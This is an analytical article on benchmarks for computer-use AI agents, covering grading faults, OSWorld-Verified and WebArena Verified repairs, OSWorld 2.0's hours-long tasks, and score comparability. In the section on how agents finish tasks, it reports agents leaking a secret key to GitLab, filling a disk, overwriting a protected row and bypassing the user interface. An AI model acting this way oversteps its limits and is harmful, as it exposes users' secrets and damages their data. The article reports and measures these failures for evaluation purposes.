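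XLANG Lab, which made OSWorld, has accepted much of the criticism. Its *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes how about ten people spent two months working through more than 300 reported problems, many of them from AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and ByteDance. The team had already spent more than 400 hours checking the tasks before the first release. It writes that reliable grading "consumes more human resources than we imagined".

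Some of the faults were hard to foresee. One task asks for double line spacing in the first two paragraphs of a document, and it's unclear whether that includes the blank line between them. The team decided to accept both versions. The team had also marked a task in the code editor VS Code as impossible, but agents then found an extension that could do it.

XLANG Lab also blames the benchmark's users. Teams that found an error had little reason to report it, and some changed the tasks in their own copies to get higher scores.

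The repaired version of WebArena comes from ServiceNow, a business software company that did not create the original benchmark. *WebArena Verified* attributes the faults to "normal benchmark maturation rather than flaws in the paradigm". The ServiceNow team checked all 812 tasks, clarified ambiguous instructions and replaced the LLM judge and the loose text matching. Agents now give answers in a fixed format, and the grader treats "Jan" and "January" as the same month. The paper gives a result for only one agent, on which false negatives fell by about 11%.

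The new version is also stricter in places. For example, the original WebArena passed an agent that had to look something up but only opened the right page. The repaired version fails it, according to ServiceNow's *Welcome to WebArena-Verified*.

Outsiders have also repaired WebVoyager. In *Emergence WebVoyager*, Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026) found that some tasks were ambiguous and that different teams ran the benchmark differently, and they wrote standard rules for it. Most of the group works at Emergence AI, which develops web agents. Neither the original WebArena team nor the original WebVoyager team seems to have published a reply to these audits, though one may exist.

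"Normal maturation" is a fair description of how the faults arose, but repairing them makes scores from different years harder to compare. Removing false negatives raises scores and removing false positives lowers them, even when the agents haven't changed. XLANG Lab mostly changed the grading programs and left the instructions alone, to keep scores as continuous as possible. But an agent could still fail a task in June 2025 and pass it in August with exactly the same actions.

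The best remedy is to grade old runs again with the new rules. ServiceNow saves the agent's answer and a record of the traffic between the browser and the website, so testers can regrade a run without restarting the website. Each result also lists the versions of the task and the grader, which matters because a test's name can be misleading. The harder subset of WebArena Verified has 137 tasks in the paper but 258 on the project's website. Older runs that lack these records can't be regraded this way, so someone has to run the old agent again.

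## Tests with longer tasks, unreliable websites and real users

Even a perfect grader can only show whether an agent completed the benchmark's tasks. How well that predicts success at real work depends on how closely the tasks resemble that work.

### What OSWorld's tasks require

Epoch AI reviewed the tasks in the original OSWorld. One reviewer categorised every task, and the other checked a random sample. They found the tasks realistic but small, typically one piece of a larger activity, such as adding page numbers to a document. Most would take a person a few minutes. Only about 5% need more than 50 actions. One of these, grading a set of multiple-choice English exams and entering the results in a spreadsheet, takes 104 actions.

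Some ordinary office work is among the 45% of tasks that need only a terminal or that an agent can largely script. One task asks the agent to fill every blank cell in part of a spreadsheet with the value above it, which takes a few lines of Python. Some models write code even when the scaffold gives them no tool for running it. Epoch AI saw Claude Sonnet 4 download Python packages to build a table of contacts.

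Vague instructions are often the hardest part. One OSWorld task asks the agent to align the first textbox on a slide to the right, which could mean moving the box or aligning the text inside it. One reviewer thought the task had a reasonable best guess, and the other found it hopelessly ambiguous. An office assistant could ask which was meant, but OSWorld told agents not to ask, so in this respect the test is harder than real work.

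About 10% of the tasks have serious errors, which Epoch AI considers normal for an AI benchmark. One task's answer key contains a miscalculated number, and another task refers to an "IMDB Top 30 list" that the reviewers couldn't identify. About 10% of tasks rely on live websites, which can change.

Epoch AI still concluded that much of the rise in scores, from under 10% to almost 70% when it wrote, reflects better computer use. The later like-for-like results for Claude models support that view, but they come from short tasks. An agent that can add page numbers to a document may still be unable to prepare the whole document.

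### A benchmark with tasks that take hours

XLANG Lab made the same criticism of its own benchmark and released a successor in June 2026. *OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan et al., 2026), the paper describing the successor, says that high accuracy on benchmarks with short, narrow tasks "overstates real progress" and hides how rarely agents finish a whole piece of work.

The new benchmark has 108 tasks. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, compared with about two minutes in the original. The team built working copies of 31 web services, including email, banking and team chat, and filled them with consistent records for each task's user. In some tasks a new message arrives while the agent is working. In others the agent has to question a simulated user, played by a language model given only certain facts about the task.

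In one task, the agent has to submit an expense claim. It has to read a guide to the reimbursement system, find the correct amount on a receipt that shows several, and match it with emails and bank records. The claim requires an employee number that appears only in an earlier report. Partway through, an email changes one of the figures. The records contain an inconsistency that the agent should ask the user about before submitting.

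Tasks have about 27 checkpoints on average, which the grader checks against the final state of the machine. Strict completion is the share of tasks in which the agent meets every checkpoint, while the partial score is the average credit it earns. Programs do most of the grading, and language models determine about 11.5% of the total score.

Claude Opus 4.8 did best in the paper. It had scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, but it completed only 20.6% of the new tasks under strict scoring, with a partial score of 54.8%. Each attempt cost about $72, or about $350 per completed task. GPT-5.5 completed 13.0% of the tasks at about $25 per attempt.

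### How much of the drop comes from strict scoring

The fall from 83.5% to 20.6% is partly a result of having more things to get right. Suppose an agent met each of 27 checkpoints 95% of the time, and that the checkpoints were independent of each other. Its chance of meeting all of them would be

0.95²⁷ ≈ 25%

An agent that rarely slipped could therefore get a strict score close to that of Opus 4.8. But its partial score would be about 95%, and Opus 4.8 scored only 54.8%. A completed task earns full credit, so the average credit on the tasks that Opus 4.8 didn't complete was

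(54.8 − 20.6) / (100 − 20.6) ≈ 43%

On average, then, an unfinished task was less than half done. Some runs probably failed on a single detail, but in the paper's analysis of agent behaviour, GPT-5.5 scored zero on 19% of tasks and Opus 4.7 on 31%.

The checkpoints also aren't independent. If they were, an agent that met each one 54.8% of the time would complete about one task in 11 million, but Opus 4.8 completed about 22 out of 108. Success on one checkpoint makes success on the others more likely, because a wrong number early on makes everything calculated from it wrong. This happens even though the grader scores each checkpoint separately, as Mengqi Yuan, the paper's first author, explained in a talk published by Snorkel AI, a data company that supported the project.

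The more useful score depends on the work. An expense claim with the wrong account code may be sent back, so partial credit is worth little, but a video edit with one bad transition could still save someone an afternoon.

A human success rate under the same rule would also help. Two annotators completed each task while the team was building the benchmark, so the tasks are possible, but their times don't show how often a skilled person would meet all 27 or so checkpoints on a first attempt. On the original OSWorld, people failed more than a quarter of much shorter tasks.

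Longer tasks were harder. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20–24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. No model the team compared completed more than 10% of those that take 137 to 163 minutes, and none completed any that take longer. Many short tasks were also hard. On 44% of the tasks that take a person less than half an hour, five models averaged less than 30% of the credit. That figure is only a rough guide, because this group of tasks is small and some of the five models were weak.

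### Why the agents failed

Yuan and colleagues found that agents could usually click the right buttons and write working code. The agents failed because they lost track of the task, and they seldom noticed or repaired their mistakes. Recovery and repair took up less than 7% of each model's activity.

In one task, the agent had to process purchase orders while messages changed the budget and the approved vendors. GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying file directly and overwrote a protected row instead of adding new ones. Opus 4.7 preserved the spreadsheet's structure but missed one colleague's approval of a purchase. In another task, agents read the dimensions from an engineering drawing and built a support bracket that looked plausible but had the wrong geometry. A person who used either result without checking it could order the wrong goods or make a part that doesn't fit.

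Some failures happen because agents see the screen only one screenshot at a time. One hotel booking page had a moving pop-up that a person would deal with in a second or two. An agent correctly located the close button, but the button had moved by the time the agent clicked.

The paper's summary also stresses that agents miss information that arrives mid-task and guess when they should ask the user. These weaknesses can't account for most of the failures. Only 10 tasks are labelled as changing while the agent works, 6 as requiring a question to the user and 6 as having a moving interface. Even if these were 22 separate tasks and Opus 4.8 failed them all, it would still have failed about 64 others. Far more tasks require an agent to combine several sources (46), infer something the instruction doesn't state (43) or keep track of many items (43).

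How an agent finishes a task also matters. In one run, an agent uploaded a secret access key along with code to GitLab, a site for sharing software projects. In another, an agent with about 398 MB of disk space left downloaded 372 MB of audio and filled the disk. In about a third of tasks, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 bypassed the interface a user would see, for example by extracting data directly from a web page's internal state.

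OSWorld 2.0 checks for some of these side effects, but it scores safety separately from completion, so an agent could meet every checkpoint and still leak a key. Even the strict completion rate may therefore overstate how often an employer would find the agent's work acceptable.

### Scores since June 2026

Scores on OSWorld 2.0 rose within months, but so many testing conditions changed that the headline numbers are hard to compare.

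| Model | Tested by | Tasks | Strict completion | Partial score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Yuan and colleagues | June release | 13.0% | 49.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Yuan and colleagues | June release | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | August release with fixes | 36.1% | 72.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | August release with fixes | 39.6% | 75.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | August release with fixes | 41.7% | 77.9% |

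The last three rows are comparable with each other because Anthropic tested all three models under the same conditions, with five runs each, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 led Opus 5 by about two tasks. The two Fable models scored zero whenever their safeguards intervened, so their scores may slightly understate what they can do.

Anthropic warns against comparing these results with earlier ones. It used the August tasks with later fixes from the benchmark's developers, plus fixes to the task setup and grading scripts that it had reported to them. These changes seem to have raised scores substantially. Steel.dev, which tracks published results, lists Anthropic's earlier partial scores as 66.1% for Fable 5 and 70.6% for Opus 5. When Anthropic tested the same models again, they scored about seven and five points higher, respectively. The old graders may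 have rejected correct work, so the new scores aren't necessarily inflated.

The earlier figures are a better guide to progress. In the same set of results, Opus 4.8 had a partial score of 55.7%, close to the 54.8% reported in the benchmark's paper, so the rise of about 15 points from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 is probably mostly real.

These figures also show that a short benchmark can overstate agents' ability at long tasks while understating their recent progress. Between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, the score on OSWorld-Verified rose by only 2.5 points, from 83.5% to 86.0%, while the partial score on OSWorld 2.0 rose by about 10 points, even before the fixes. Agents are now close to the ceiling of OSWorld-Verified, so its scores no longer reflect all of their improvement.

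OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 72.6% for that model and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The simulations behind these scores also produced time estimates of about 40 minutes per task for Astra and 75 for Sol. According to Steel.dev, both scores are partial scores on a subset of the August tasks that runs offline. The results suggest that Astra is better and faster than Sol, but they can't show whether it is better than Fable 5.1.

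Other teams have also changed the tools that agents use. *OSWorld 2.0* tested agents that worked from screenshots, whereas *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) describes an agent that can also run commands in a terminal. The latter paper used the same Qwen model for the agent, the simulated user and the part of the grading that needs a language model. A model that grades its own work may be too lenient, although programs determine most of the score.

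Snorkel AI's leaderboard lists Claude Opus 5 twice with the same effort and tool settings, at 44.33% and 31.43% strict completion, with no explanation for the difference. Small gaps between agents on that leaderboard therefore mean little unless the same team ran both agents on the same version of the tasks.

As of December 5, 2026, the leaderboard had no OSWorld 2.0 results for the newest leading models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. The same site lists both on Agents' Last Exam, another test of long professional tasks, where GPT-6.2 Astra passed 47.5% and Fable 5.2 passed 46.9%. Those scores can't replace OSWorld 2.0 results, because graphical software is the main tool in only 34% of the public tasks in Agents' Last Exam. But they suggest that the best models still fail about half of the long tasks that test designers set them.

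### Whether the longer tasks are typical

OSWorld 2.0 is closer to professional work than the original OSWorld, but its tasks aren't a random sample of what people do at work. A small group of trained annotators created about 90% of them. The annotators drew on their own work and online discussions, and learned about unfamiliar fields from tutorials, documentation and the software itself. Only a small share of the tasks came from interviews with people who do the jobs.

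The team also wanted work that agents find difficult, so when choosing video tutorials to build tasks around, it rejected any task that an agent could do from background knowledge or with a simple script. This makes sense for a test meant to expose weaknesses, but agents may complete more of the routine, easily scripted tasks in someone's work than the benchmark score implies.

Other choices make the test easier than real work. The copied websites don't block agents, change their layout or go down halfway through a payment. Yuan said in the talk that the benchmark doesn't cover the specialised software used in medicine, law and finance. A score of 40% could therefore understate how well an agent would perform in one office and overstate it in another.

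### Unreliable websites and real users

The copied websites make results repeatable, but they leave out the failures that people meet every day. WAREX injects faults into three existing benchmarks, WebArena, WebVoyager and REAL. Running the same agent on the same tasks with and without the faults isolates the effect of an unreliable website. The researchers still have to decide which faults to inject and how often. If half of all pages fail to load in the test but only one in a thousand does in practice, the drop in scores will be a poor guide to ordinary use.

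ClawBench, from April 2026, tests agents on everyday tasks on live websites. Live sites have realistic faults, so no one has to invent them, but the faults change from day to day. An agent could score lower than a weaker one because it was tested when the faults were worse, so a fair comparison needs repeated runs of both agents at about the same time.

Both approaches still rely on tasks that researchers chose. Another approach lets users submit their own requests and watch two anonymous agents attempt them on separate computers. The user then marks whether each agent was correct and which was better. This captures vague and unusual requests that a benchmark designer might not think of. But the preferences don't measure how often agents succeed, because a user can prefer one of two failed attempts. People trying out a free service may also ask for different things than they would with their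 own email or bank account open.

The most direct evidence would come from agents that people already use. A developer could draw a random sample of requests, remove private details and have outsiders judge whether the agent did what the user wanted. About 400 requests would be enough to estimate the completion rate to within five percentage points. The judges would need to see the result in the user's account as well as the agent's final message.

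Even a careful estimate of this kind could be misleading. Users learn what an agent is bad at and stop asking for it, which raises the completion rate without any improvement in the agent. They may also step in when it gets stuck, so the developer would have to count assisted successes separately. A useful report would include how often users took over, abandoned a task or had to undo something the agent did. A person needs to know these numbers before leaving an agent to work alone, and benchmark scores can't provide them.
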